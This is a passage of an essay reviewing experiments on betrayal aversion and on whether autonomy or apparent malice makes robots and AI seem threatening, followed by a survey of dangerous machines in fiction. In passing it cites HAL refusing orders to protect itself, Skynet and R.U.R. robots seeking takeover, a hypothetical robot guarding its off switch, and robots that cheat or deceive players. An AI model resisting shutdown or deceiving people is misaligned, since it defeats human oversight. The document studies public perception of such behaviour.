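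The result has held up in a larger sample. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) combined the American data with new experiments in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, covering 833 students in total. Across the six countries, people were less willing to take the risk when a person decided the outcome. The difference was largest in Oman and was statistically significant in four of the countries taken separately. The samples for single countries were fairly small (China's 108 people, for example, were divided among three games), so the lack of a significant difference in one country is only weak evidence that the effect is absent there.

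The method is meant to measure how much a player minds losing to a person, whatever she believes about people's honesty. Even if she thinks most people are selfish, she can say that she would trust a stranger if the odds were 40 per cent. The stranger keeps the $22 because he wants the money, not necessarily out of malice, and the player's $2 loss is a side effect.

Betrayal aversion extends to objects. The ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds* describes an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff in which people chose between two cars. One had an airbag that was more likely to save a life in a serious accident but had a tiny chance of causing a death. Most people chose the car with the less effective airbag.

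The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011) retells another of their examples, in which one flat has an old smoke alarm and a 2 per cent risk of death by fire, and another has a newer alarm and a risk of 1.01 per cent. A smoke alarm cannot make or break a promise, but a death that it causes seems to bother people more than one that it fails to prevent.

Emotion seems to drive these choices. Across five studies, Koehler and Gershoff's *Safety First?* found that people were more willing to choose the safer product when something dampened their emotional response. They were more willing, for example, if the product would do harm by failing to act, if they saw the risks in a picture, or if they were choosing for somebody else.

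The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein had treated reactions of this kind as moral rules of thumb that can lead people astray. Koehler and Gershoff replied in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (2005) that people do have reason to avoid betrayal. This is easy to accept in the trust game, where a player may give up a little money to avoid the unpleasantness of being cheated. The argument is a weaker defence of choosing the old smoke alarm, since nearly a hundred extra deaths is a lot to accept for never having to distrust an alarm.

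*Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports a preregistered experiment on 888 US residents in March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were deciding whether to get vaccinated. More than a third of the participants were averse to betrayal by a vaccine, and this lowered acceptance by 8 to 26 per cent, depending on the kind of betrayal. Choices like these show what people will do to avoid a risk, but not whether they feel afraid, angry or merely uneasy.

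### Whether sharks mean it

Only one of the studies described here asked people how afraid they were, and it was about sharks. The University of Sydney's *The public fear sharks less when they understand their behaviour* (2017) describes a study by Christopher Pepin-Neff and Thomas Wynter, who surveyed aquarium visitors before and after they walked through a glass tunnel with sharks swimming overhead. Visitors were less afraid once they understood shark behaviour better, including that sharks do not hurt people intentionally. They were also less likely to blame sharks for biting swimmers and surfers.

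This is what one would expect if people fear a shark more when they think it means to hurt them. But the visitors also learned how sharks behave, and may have concluded that sharks bite people less often than they had thought. That would be a reason to fear sharks less whatever their motives. The visitors had also just stood underneath several sharks without being harmed. And people who pay to visit an aquarium may already be more inclined than most to think well of sharks.

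Beliefs about intention could also affect what people want done about sharks. Governments sometimes respond to a fatal bite as if the public will demand revenge. Wynter said the research echoed earlier studies, which had found little public support for killing sharks and a greater desire for conservation. Those findings describe overall support and don't show whether people who stop believing that sharks attack on purpose become less willing to have them killed. A more direct test would send two groups through the same tunnel, give both the same figures on how often sharks bite, and tell only one group that sharks don't attack on purpose.

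## Experiments on whether autonomy makes robots and AI seem threatening

Researchers can control what people believe about a machine more easily than what they believe about a shark, because the machine can be one they have never heard of. Several teams have used this to study autonomy by telling some people that a robot or an AI system acts on its own and others that it only follows orders, then asking both groups how threatening they find such machines.

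Higher threat ratings for machines presented as autonomous would show that autonomy adds to perceived threat, but not that a machine must seem autonomous to be threatening at all. Similarly, wind may make people more afraid of a cliff edge, but many are afraid of it without wind. The best evidence that autonomy is unnecessary would be people finding a machine threatening while firmly believing it has no autonomy.

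### Robots that can disregard commands

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed people in the United States a video of robots performing tasks. One group learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while the other learned that they were not autonomous and could only follow commands.

The first group rated robots in general as more threatening, in terms of both realistic threat and identity threat. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to account statistically for these attitudes, but realistic threat was often the better explanation. People who oppose robotics research may therefore be thinking more about their jobs and safety than about the special place of human beings.

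The description of the autonomous robots combines working without commands with disregarding them, but a machine can do one without the other. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans its own route but stops whenever its owner presses a button works without commands and never disregards one. A remote-controlled crane whose radio link has failed keeps swinging whatever its operator does, but it doesn't choose its movements. If people feared the crane but not the vacuum cleaner, they would be afraid of losing control rather than of autonomy. Złotowski and colleagues compared robots that had both properties with robots that had neither, so their result fits either explanation.

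The mixture at least matches how people use the word. Before the experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) asked 124 Americans to define autonomy, and the answers were about independence, freedom, decision-making and control. Another 100 people ranked the capacities they associated with it, and the core ones included free will, independence from others and changing one's goals, which would presumably allow a machine to refuse an order.

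So the video experiment is about autonomy in the strongest sense, the ability to choose goals. People might not mind a machine that only runs unattended or chooses its own means. The result also doesn't contradict Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, who argued that giving up direct control is no reason for fear if people keep overall control, because nobody has overall control of robots that can ignore everyone.

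### Feeling in control

Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, studied the feeling of control. They invited 125 people to a laboratory to interact with a virtual reality character that the participants believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. The researchers expected people to feel two kinds of threat, an immediate one to their physical safety and a more abstract one to human uniqueness. Control over the situation and attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened people felt, and those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system.

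These are correlations. Having little control could make someone feel threatened, but someone already nervous of the character might also feel less in control. The study helps to explain why some people were more uneasy than others, but it can't show whether a scripted system would have bothered them less, because all 125 met a supposedly autonomous one. Some of the unease may also have come from the task, since having your personality judged can be unpleasant even when a human psychologist does it.

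The worry about human uniqueness is part of a larger idea about machines that seem too human. In 1970 the Japanese robotics professor Masahiro Mori warned that people find robots creepy when they look almost, but not quite, human, an effect he called the uncanny valley. In *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits*, Stein and MacDorman describe a second, "uncanny valley of mind", an aversion to machines that behave, think or feel too much like humans. They add that it may not matter whether the machine really has emotions, because the impression alone can feel unpleasant.

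In 2017, Stein and Peter Ohler compared people's reactions to virtual characters they thought were scripted with their reactions to ones they thought were autonomous. But an autonomous character may also seem to have feelings. Pauketat and colleagues point out that researchers have interpreted people's reactions to such characters' autonomy as reactions to their sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Researchers have to vary autonomy and sentience separately to find out which one bothers people.

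### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The researchers varied Corion's autonomy in Experiment 1, its sentience in Experiment 2, and both in Experiments 3 and 4, which used four versions of Corion.

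Each description consisted of seven statements and a short example. The Corion without autonomy could never turn itself on and did not act independently. When a cool breeze cooled the room, it stayed off until somebody needed a new calculation. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when the breeze came in, decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations, and kept reading about the world for a long time. It chose its own goals, but the worst thing it did was leave its calculations undone.

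Both groups then read about Corion's working day. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and told it to work overtime, although all its colleagues could stop. Since both groups read the same story, it can't by itself explain a difference between them. But it could have made the autonomous version more worrying, because an assistant that can change its goals might seem more dangerous after being treated unfairly.

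The researchers measured perceived harm by asking people how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with three statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". The statements were about robots and AIs in general, not Corion in particular. In Experiment 1, the 129 people who read about the autonomous Corion gave ratings about 0.48 points higher than the 125 who read about the other version (*d* = 0.28).

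### What a *d* of 0.28 looks like

This difference is small. If we pick one reader of each version at random, the reader of the autonomous version will give a rating 0.28 standard deviations higher on average. But both ratings vary from person to person, so the gap between them varies more than either rating does, with a standard deviation √2 (about 1.41) times as large.

The average gap is therefore 0.28 / 1.41, or about 0.20, of its own standard deviation. If the answers are bell-shaped, the reader of the autonomous version gives the higher harm rating in about 58 of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 if autonomy made no difference.

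The table gives the results of all four experiments. The values of *d* for autonomy in Experiments 3 and 4 are converted from the test statistics that Pauketat and colleagues report.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm (*d*) | How often the reader of the autonomous version gives the higher rating | Effect of sentience on perceived harm (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
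| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | 58% | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | 57% | About zero |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | 53% | No reliable effect |

Autonomy raised perceived harm each time the researchers varied it, which is good evidence that the effect is real. But the effect was never large, and it was smallest in the largest experiment. The average of the three results, weighted toward the larger experiments, is a *d* of about 0.17, which corresponds to 55 pairs in 100.

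The decline from 0.28 to 0.11 could be due to chance, since Experiment 1 was small enough that the true effect could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.5. A change in wording could also explain it. The descriptions in the first three experiments included explicit labels for autonomy and sentience, but the researchers removed them in the fourth in case they clashed with participants' existing ideas. Removing them may also have given participants fewer hints about what the researchers expected.

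The effect was small even though people took in the description. In Experiment 1, one group rated Corion's autonomy at 12 out of 100 on average and the other at 75, a *d* of 3.2. But the groups differed by only about half a point in how harmful they thought AI was.

A more likely reason is that the harm questions were about AI in general. Someone who has just read that Corion can't turn itself on still knows about chatbots, self-driving cars and killer robots in films. Suppose the autonomous Corion seemed 3 points more dangerous than the other one, and Corion counted for a sixth of a person's opinion of AI. That person's answer would rise by half a point, about as much as in Experiment 1. Nobody knows the real proportion, but the two groups' answers might well have differed more if the questions had been about Corion itself.

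### Respect and bans

The same description also made people more considerate towards machines. Readers of the autonomous version agreed more with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". In Experiment 1, the effect size for these statements was 0.44, larger than for perceived harm. The two effects are compatible, since people often think that an adult is both more dangerous than a small child and more entitled to make his own decisions.

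Autonomy did not significantly raise support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that varied it. The proposals included a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". This result seems at odds with the opposition to robotics research that Złotowski and colleagues found, and with another of Pauketat and colleagues' findings, that people who saw more harm in AI tended to support bans. The correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was between 0.45 and 0.58 in all four experiments.

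But a small rise in perceived harm would produce only a tiny rise in support for bans. The correlation between the two was 0.51 in Experiment 1, so a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in perceived harm would be expected to raise support for bans by about 0.14. The observed rise was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero with 254 people. So the experiment can't show that people who feel threatened by autonomous AI are unwilling to restrict it. A ban on enhancing humans also has little to do with an office assistant, and people might have responded differently to a proposal that Corion should always have an off switch.

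### Machines that can feel

In Experiment 2, some people read about a sentient Corion that felt intense pleasure at a cool breeze and stayed content for a long time afterwards, while others read about a Corion that felt nothing. Those who read about the sentient version rated AI as more harmful (*d* = 0.32), a slightly larger effect than autonomy had produced. Sentience made no reliable difference in Experiments 3 and 4.

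The reason may be that participants assumed a sentient robot was also autonomous. In Experiment 2, the researchers didn't say whether Corion was autonomous, and participants rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher on autonomy than the non-sentient one, on a scale from 0 to 100. In Experiments 3 and 4, participants read both whether Corion could feel and whether it was autonomous. Reading about a Corion that could feel but wasn't autonomous (it enjoyed the breeze but couldn't turn itself on) did not make AI seem more harmful.

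Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience can seem threatening because it makes people think of autonomy. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 supports this. They also suggest that the change may have occurred because ChatGPT had come out by the time of Experiment 3, so participants had been reading different news about AI.

Other studies may have the same problem. If people assume that a machine with feelings is autonomous, they may assume the same of a machine that looks human or is very clever. An experiment that varies only a machine's looks could then also change how autonomous it seems.

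A humanlike mind doesn't always make people feel threatened, though. *Methodological Details Appendix*, an online supplement to five preregistered studies, reports a pretest in which 80 people learned about an agent called Atlas. Some read that Atlas had a good deal of mind, and the rest read that it had little. On the threat questions that Złotowski and colleagues had used, the two groups averaged 2.81 and 2.84. But with only 80 people, the pretest could easily have missed an effect as large as that of Corion's autonomy in Experiment 1.

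### The version with neither trait

The experiments did not confirm Pauketat and colleagues' prediction that the Corion with neither autonomy nor sentience would produce the lowest harm ratings. That result would be expected if those two traits were the main things people feared in AI. In Experiment 3, people who read about the Corion with both traits saw more harm in AI than people who read about the one with neither, but the gap between the autonomous Corion without sentience and the one with neither was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.067). In Experiment 4, no two versions differed reliably.

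The lack of reliable differences between pairs of versions doesn't show that the version with neither trait is as threatening as the others. Experiment 4 had about 360 readers for each version, too few to reliably detect a gap of 0.11 between two versions. The effect of autonomy appeared only when the researchers combined versions and compared 726 people with 725. These results are roughly what one would expect if autonomy mattered a little.

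The version with neither trait is also a poor test of whether people fear machines without autonomy, because participants already have opinions about AI. In a 2023 national survey that Pauketat and colleagues cite, 48 per cent of American adults agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. Someone with that view would probably rate AI as harmful after reading about any version of Corion. They might hold the view because they think of most AI as autonomous, and one paragraph about an inert assistant is unlikely to change that.

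### Human looks, skill and failure

Other experiments point to sources of threat and unease with no obvious connection to autonomy. One is the combination of human looks and superior skill. Researchers showed people a video of either an android, a robot made to look very much like a person, or a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape but is plainly a machine. They also told some participants that the new robots could outperform humans on various physical and mental tasks. Among these participants, those who watched the android found robots more threatening and were less willing to support robotics research than those who watched the humanoid robot.

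Participants who heard nothing about the robots' abilities found robots about equally threatening whichever video they had watched. A human face made robots more threatening only when participants were also told that the robots were better than people at what people do. The android then seemed a greater threat to jobs and safety as well as to human identity. This makes sense if people were imagining a machine taking someone's place, which it could do even if it followed every order.

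Human looks can also make a very simple machine unsettling. Pauketat and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Stein and others in which people felt uneasy about a complex AI with or without a humanlike body, but about a simple algorithm only when it had one. Few people would expect a simple algorithm to choose its own goals, so this is fairly good evidence that a machine can cause unease without seeming autonomous. It also fits Carroll's idea that things seem impure when they mix the animate with the inanimate. But people can find something eerie, such as a shop dummy, without thinking it will hurt them.

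Some of a robot's abilities may disturb people no matter who controls it. Grundke (2023), in *Head and Heart*, ran two online experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, on robots that could apparently read minds. People found robots that read thoughts eerier than robots that read emotions, as humans routinely do. A completely obedient robot with no goals of its own could still pass someone's thoughts on to an employer or the police, so people might reasonably dislike it.

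Grundke also found that people were averse to robots that failed. In two more experiments, with 559 and 396 people, participants watched videos of a human harming a robot. Their aversion depended on how incompetent the robot seemed, not on its mental capabilities, as Grundke had expected. It made little difference to people that the human's attack had caused the robot to look incompetent.

Incompetence can be a good reason to fear a robot, although aversion to an incompetent robot might be closer to contempt. A delivery robot that can't tell an arm from a kerb is dangerous even if it stops immediately when told to, because the order may come too late. This may be part of why people worry about autonomous machines, since humans have less chance to catch a robot's mistakes when it acts on its own. Złotowski and colleagues' participants could have been worried about such mistakes or about autonomy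 itself when they rated the threat to safety.

None of these comparisons was between an autonomous machine and one without autonomy, so participants may have assumed that all the machines had some autonomy. Even so, a machine very probably doesn't need autonomy to seem threatening, since many people fear guns and nuclear reactors, which don't choose anything. It's less certain that people would as readily fear a robot they knew did nothing without orders, because people seem inclined to assume that a robot that moves and talks acts for itself.

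Feeling threatened by a machine doesn't always make people want to avoid it. Grundke had 104 people work with a small robot called NAO in a laboratory and 589 work with a simulated AI online. In both cases, people felt that the machine threatened their status when it could do job-relevant tasks better than they could. Those who felt more threatened were more willing to interact with the machine, although Grundke had expected them to be less willing. This was apparently because the machines that seemed most useful also threatened people's status the most.

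## Experiments on whether people see malice in machines

None of the machines in the experiments on autonomy attacked anybody, so participants had little reason to see malice in them. Malice in a machine can frighten people only if they think they see it. Someone who watches a robot hit a patient may think that the robot is cruel, that its software has failed, or that a person told it to hit the patient. Any of these explanations might frighten her, but only the first involves malice in the machine itself.

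### A care robot and an old man

In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Küster (2020) tested how people perceive a robot that attacks a human. In their first experiment, 125 people read about social robots that might one day work as carers, then read a story about an old man who trips while walking. In one version his care robot attacks him, and in the other it fails to support him.

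Participants rated the robot's behaviour from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional). The attack averaged 2.86 and the failure to help 2.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants thought even the attack was closer to an accident, but they still judged it wrong. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), the attack averaged 2.42 and the failure to help 4.38, which is near the neutral point.

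Some participants read versions that described the robot's internal states as well as its actions, but this made no reliable difference to how intentional they thought its behaviour was. Perhaps they assumed the robot was faulty, since people wouldn't expect a manufacturer to sell a care robot that attacks patients.

The second experiment used pictures. Each of 112 people saw the old man about to fall, with a robot that was attacking him with a club, reaching out to him, or showing no reaction. The attack scored 5.89 for intention, up from 2.86 in the written story. Much of that rise came with the switch to pictures, because even the robot that showed no reaction scored 4.92. The attack scored about one point higher than the other two pictures, compared with half a point higher with the story. The gap probably widened in part because a raised club is hard to mistake for a malfunction.

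In the third experiment, 129 people watched a short animation in which a robot or a human either kicked an old man in the back so that he fell, or ran to him as he was falling and knelt beside him. The kick scored 6.30 for intention and the rescue 4.52, with no reliable difference between the robot and the human. So people will say that a robot hurt someone on purpose if they can see it happen.

The participants may still not have seen malice in the strict sense. A robot that kicks a man to keep him away from its off switch also acts intentionally, and the participants weren't asked why the robot had acted as it did.

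### Two theories about harmful minds

Some people would take a robot's decision to hurt someone as proof that it had acquired a humanlike mind. Swiderska and Küster asked whether harming someone makes a robot seem to have more of a mind, and compared two theories that imply different answers.

According to moral typecasting theory, which Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2009, people see a moral event as involving an agent, who acts, and a patient, who is acted on. They expect the agent to be able to plan and act, and the patient to be able to feel. A robot that attacks or rescues a man should therefore seem to have more agency than one that merely fails to catch him, because it fills the agent's role more clearly.

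Dehumanisation theory is based on the observation that people deny humanlike mental capacities to those they condemn. In six earlier experiments, Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza found that people saw less agency in malevolent agents than in benevolent or neutral ones. If people judge robots the same way, an attacking robot should seem to have less of a mind than a helpful one.

| Experiment | Act | Compared with | Intention ratings | Capacities people saw less of in the attacker |
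|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Attack | Failure to help | 2.86 and 2.40 | Agency, consciousness |
| Images | Attack with a club | Reaching out | 5.89 and 4.71 | Experience |
| Images | Attack with a club | No reaction | 5.89 and 4.92 | None |
| Animation (robots and humans together) | Kick | Rescue | 6.30 and 4.52 | Agency, consciousness, experience |

The results favour dehumanisation, but not as consistently as Swiderska and Küster suggest. In the picture experiment, people credited the attacking robot with slightly more experience than the robot that showed no reaction (2.67 against 2.42 out of 7), and the helpful robot with more than either (3.39). Kindness seems to have raised the ratings, rather than cruelty lowering them. Swiderska and Küster point out that people may also have read the helpful robot's expression as fear for the man.

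The questions about agency are also a problem, because the word covers both the ability to get things done and the ability to govern oneself. A frightening attacker might have plenty of the first and none of the second. The questions included whether the robot could control its actions and whether it could understand right from wrong. Anyone who has just seen a robot kick an old man has some reason to answer no to both, which would lower the robot's agency score even if she thought it capable of planning another attack.

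A companion experiment fits moral typecasting better. In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) made the robot the victim. They showed 253 people a hand pointing a taser at a human or robotic face, or offering it a flower. The two gestures made no reliable difference to how much of a mind people saw in the face, as typecasting predicts, because both put the face in the patient's role. A burn on the face made people see more of a mind in it, whether it was human or robotic.

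### Unease at a malicious robot

Swiderska and Küster also asked how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out the figure's appearance made people feel. The robot's average rating was 4.18 out of 7 when it behaved malevolently and 2.84 when it behaved benevolently, compared with 4.87 and 2.47 for the human figure. The preprint reports these numbers with the picture experiment, but the pictures contained no human attacker, and the degrees of freedom (which reflect the number of people and groups) match the animation experiment.

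The difference for the robot corresponds to a *d* of about 0.78, much larger than the effect of autonomy on perceived harm in the experiments on Corion, the imaginary assistant. But the Corion questions were about AI in general, while the questions here were about the figure people had just watched.

The two cases also differed in more than the robot's motive. In one, the robot knocked the man down with a kick, while in the other he was already falling and the robot came to help. Some of the unease could have come from seeing a robot injure someone, whatever its motive. An animation of a robot backing into him by accident would have helped to separate the effect of the motive from the effect of the injury.

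The questions about unease came from Gray and Wegner's *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012), which traces the creepiness of humanlike machines to the impression that they can feel, rather than that they can plan and act. That explanation doesn't fit the malevolent robot. If the unease ratings do belong to the animation, the behaviour that made the figures more unsettling also made people credit them with less feeling. People may feel one kind of unease at a machine that seems to have feelings it shouldn't, and another at a machine that seems to lack the feelings that would stop it from hurting someone.

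### Judging machines by results

Readers of the written story condemned the robot's attack although they doubted that it was intentional. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern across dozens of stories. The researchers showed 5,904 people in the United States descriptions of actions, telling some that a human had acted and others that a machine had. For many of the stories, participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong the action was. The researchers concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

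The slogan simplifies a statistical model. Each rating runs from 0 to 1, where a wrongness of 0 means extremely right and 1 means extremely wrong. Leaving out a constant, the model predicts wrongness from harm *H* and intention *I* like this:

- For a machine: 0.345*H* − 0.168*I* + 0.303*HI*
- For a human: 0.182*H* − 0.163*I* + 0.513*HI*

The middle term is negative because intending a harmless act tends to make it better. Someone who corrects an unfair hiring decision on purpose deserves more credit than someone who does so by accident. The last term, harm multiplied by intention, measures how much worse a harmful act becomes when it is deliberate.

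When an action is as harmful as possible, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.35 (0.513 − 0.163) to its wrongness if a human does it, and about 0.14 (0.303 − 0.168) if a machine does. At that level of harm, people therefore give a machine's intentions about two-fifths of the weight they give a human's. At half that level, intention adds about 0.09 for a human and almost nothing for a machine.

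People also disagreed less about whether machines had intentions than about whether humans did. They tended to see either a lot of intention or very little in a human action, while their ratings of machines clustered in between. When a tree fell in front of a car, for example, they saw more intention in a self-driving car than in a human driver. They excused the driver's accident as bad luck but seemed to treat the car's as an error.

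Hidalgo and colleagues warn that their model rests on an assumption they know to be untrue. It treats harm and intention as fixed inputs, but people's ratings of both changed depending on whether they thought a human or a machine had acted. The stories also largely leave out malice. Those about physical harm mostly involve accidents and risky decisions, such as how to respond to a tsunami, rather than a machine that sets out to injure somebody. People might give more weight to a machine's intentions if it were openly cruel.

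In *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022) found in three experiments that people blamed an AI system more when they thought it had done harm intentionally. They blamed the company and the developers more than the system. Someone who assigns blame this way may think the danger lies with the people who built the machine, and may also worry about their next product.

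### A robot that cheats

People are more likely to see intentions in a machine that cheats. In 2010, Short, Hart and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a robot that sometimes played fairly, sometimes claimed to have won when it had lost, and sometimes changed its gesture after seeing that it was losing. Players treated the robot more like an agent when it cheated, especially when it changed its gesture. Short and colleagues inferred that cheating makes people think the robot wants to win. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes and builds on this experiment.

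Litoiu and colleagues later had the robot cheat to win, lose or tie. Players were more likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win. The team took this as evidence that humans evolved a "cheating detector" to protect them from exploitation. But people may also look harder for a culprit when something bad happens to them, or may see a mind behind any breach of social rules.

Yasuda and colleagues tested the last of these explanations on 80 people, who each played 30 rounds. Twice in the middle of the game, after losing a round, the robot cheated by changing its gesture to win, swore, insulted the player by saying they had won but were still bad at the game, or stretched its hand. The cheating, swearing and insult all got an emotional reaction, but the swearing and insult more often amused players, while the cheating more often left them angry, confused or surprised.

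The researchers also counted how much players talked. Players whose robot stretched its hand spoke 6.5 per cent of their words in those two rounds, about what one would expect if nothing had happened, since two rounds out of 30 are 6.7 per cent of the game. The share was 35 per cent for cheating, 15 per cent for the insult and 10 per cent for the swearing. After the game, only the players who had been cheated were reliably more likely than the hand-stretching group to describe the robot as an agent. With 20 people in each group, however, the researchers could not show that cheating differed from the insult on this measure.

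When the robot cheats, it harms the player as a means to winning the game. The insult is closer to malice, because the robot gains nothing from it, but players laughed. They may have assumed that a programmer had written the line as a joke, and they might have been less amused if the robot could have hurt them.

These results seem to conflict with those of Swiderska and Küster, who found in two of three experiments that people attributed less agency to robots that attacked. The difference may lie in how easily people could explain what the robot did. A robot that changes paper to scissors at the right moment wins, so the obvious explanation is that it wanted to win. A care robot gains nothing by attacking its patient. Observers can explain the attack by malice or by a broken part, and with most machines the broken part is the better guess. Malice may therefore be harder to recognise in a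 machine than selfishness.

People can also see bad intentions in very simple robots. In the *Scammed by robots* experiment, a robot adviser gave players a false recommendation in the final round, and they lost all their winnings. This one apparent deception made them think worse of the adviser and, at least for a while, of robots in general.

### Machines that behave unpredictably

Something that behaves unpredictably can also seem to have a mind. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) argue that people attribute humanlike minds to things partly because they want to understand, predict and control their surroundings. We know a lot about how humans think, so treating a puzzling object as human gives us a starting point for understanding it. Dennett recommended the intentional stance for a similar reason, but he was proposing a way to predict behavior,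 while Waytz and colleagues wanted to explain why people habitually see minds in things.

Waytz and colleagues found in five studies that people attributed more of a humanlike mind to a thing if it seemed unpredictable or if they had more reason to predict it correctly. In a sixth, thinking of a thing as humanlike made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people watched moving marbles. People who had no control over the marbles described them more as if they had intentions than people who did.

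This suggests one way autonomy could make a machine seem malicious. A machine that chooses its own means is harder to predict and control than one that repeats a fixed cycle. If it then causes harm, its owner has several reasons to look for an intention behind it. Earlier experiments by Carey Morewedge, one of the paper's authors, found that people are more likely to blame an intentional agent for events that are bad or unexpected. An oven that burns loaves unpredictably, usually when guests are coming, can start to seem more spiteful than one that burns every loaf.

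Waytz and colleagues note that such beliefs range from weak metaphors to firm convictions. Someone who complains that her oven hates her probably isn't afraid of it. People can also see a mind in a machine without seeing a bad one, as they do with their pets.

The attack in the written story was also unexpected, yet it made people see less agency in the robot. Waytz and colleagues allow that people may not use the concept of a mind to explain behaviour if another concept explains it better. One such explanation, familiar to anyone who has owned a machine, is that the machine is broken.

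### Separating malice from autonomy

None of these experiments varied malice and autonomy separately and then measured fear. Swiderska and Küster varied the robot's apparent intentions but not its autonomy, and Pauketat and colleagues varied Corion's autonomy but never made it cruel. A viewer who sees a robot kick a man may assume that it decided to do so on its own, just as readers assumed that a Corion with feelings was autonomous. The unease at the kicking robot could therefore come from its malice, its apparent autonomy, or both.

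McKee, Bai and Fiske found in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (2023) that AI systems seemed warmer when their interests matched people's own, and more competent when they operated without human direction. Psychologists use "warmth" for the judgement of whether someone means us well, and "competence" for the judgement of whether they can carry out what they intend. If the same holds for threatening machines, malice would add to fear by giving people a reason to expect harm, and autonomy by giving them a reason to think the machine could cause it. But a system can have competing interests without being malicious, and people can judge it to be low in warmth without fearing it.

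A direct test could show four groups the same film of a robot knocking a man down and give each group a different explanation. The robot was either crossing the room to fetch something or trying to hurt the man, and either a person had given it that goal or it had chosen the goal itself. The experimenters would tell every group the same likelihood that the robot would injure someone again, then ask how afraid people would be to share a room with it. If people feared a robot that was given a cruel goal as much as one that chose it, malice would not need the strongest kind of autonomy to be frightening.

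The researchers would have to check what participants believed, because some would probably not believe that a robot could want to hurt anyone, and others would assume that any cruel robot had chosen to be cruel. The researchers would also need many more participants than Swiderska and Küster had. If autonomy affected fear about as much as it affected perceived harm in the Corion experiments, they would need roughly 1,100 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

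## Dangerous machines in fiction

Writers and film-makers have been inventing dangerous machines for over a century, some much crueller or more independent than others. It is hard to tell from comparing two films how much these traits affect an audience's fear, because the films also differ in their plots, actors and music. But a story that frightens its audience shows that people can find such a machine frightening, whether or not anyone could build one.

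### Six machines and a shark

The table sorts some well-known examples by autonomy and malice, with the shark from *Jaws* for comparison.

| Machine or animal | Autonomy | Why it harms people | Malice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot Maria, *Metropolis* (1927) | Chooses means | Its inventor wants to ruin the city | The inventor's |
| The robots, *R.U.R.* (1920) | Choose goals | To take over from their masters | Some |
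| HAL 9000, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Chooses means, refuses orders | To protect itself and its mission | No |
| Skynet, *The Terminator* (1984) | Chooses goals | It sees people as a threat | No |
| The Terminator, same film | Chooses means | Skynet sent it to kill | Debatable |
| AM, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Chooses goals | It hates them | Yes |
| The shark, *Jaws* (1975) | An animal's own goals | Food | No |

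In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers kill nearly the whole human race. They have a grievance, since people built them to be servants. One of the robots, Radius, says he wants no master, but he also wants to be a master himself. The robots spare a builder called Alquist because he works with his hands as they do. They kill mainly to take over, although resentment plays a part.

The Terminator is harder to classify. Skynet, a military computer network, sends it to kill Sarah Connor so that her son can't grow up to lead the human resistance. If she could no longer have children, Skynet would have no reason to kill her, but the Terminator would probably carry on, because killing her is its whole mission. That persistence fits the pattern of malice, but the Terminator has no apparent interest in making her suffer.

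### Machines that follow orders

The robot Maria never chooses a goal of its own. The inventor Rotwang builds it to look like Maria, a woman the workers trust, and it incites them to riot while he watches from a safe distance. Rebecca Jones, in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025), locates the danger in Rotwang's control of the robot, not in a loss of control. But the robot has to work out how to sway a crowd, so it has autonomy in the middle sense. It also looks malicious. When the workers burn it at the stake, it laughs wildly until its human face melts away, and a viewer could easily forget that the plan was Rotwang's.

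The Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) acts without malice or choice. The Soviet Union built it to prevent a war, and it will automatically wipe out life on Earth if anyone attacks the country or tries to disarm the device. Stanley Kubrick, the director, told Gelmis in *The Film Director as Superstar* that he had planned a serious film about accidental nuclear war, but the most truthful ideas kept turning out to be the ones people would laugh at. The film became a comedy, though much of its humor depends on the machine being alarming.

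Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell University, divides negative feelings about AI into two groups in Live Science's *Why Does Artificial Intelligence Scare Us So Much?* (2018). The first is the fear that AI will become conscious and try to destroy us, and the second is the fear that immoral people will use it for evil. The Doomsday Machine fits neither group, since it has no mind and nobody wants it to go off.

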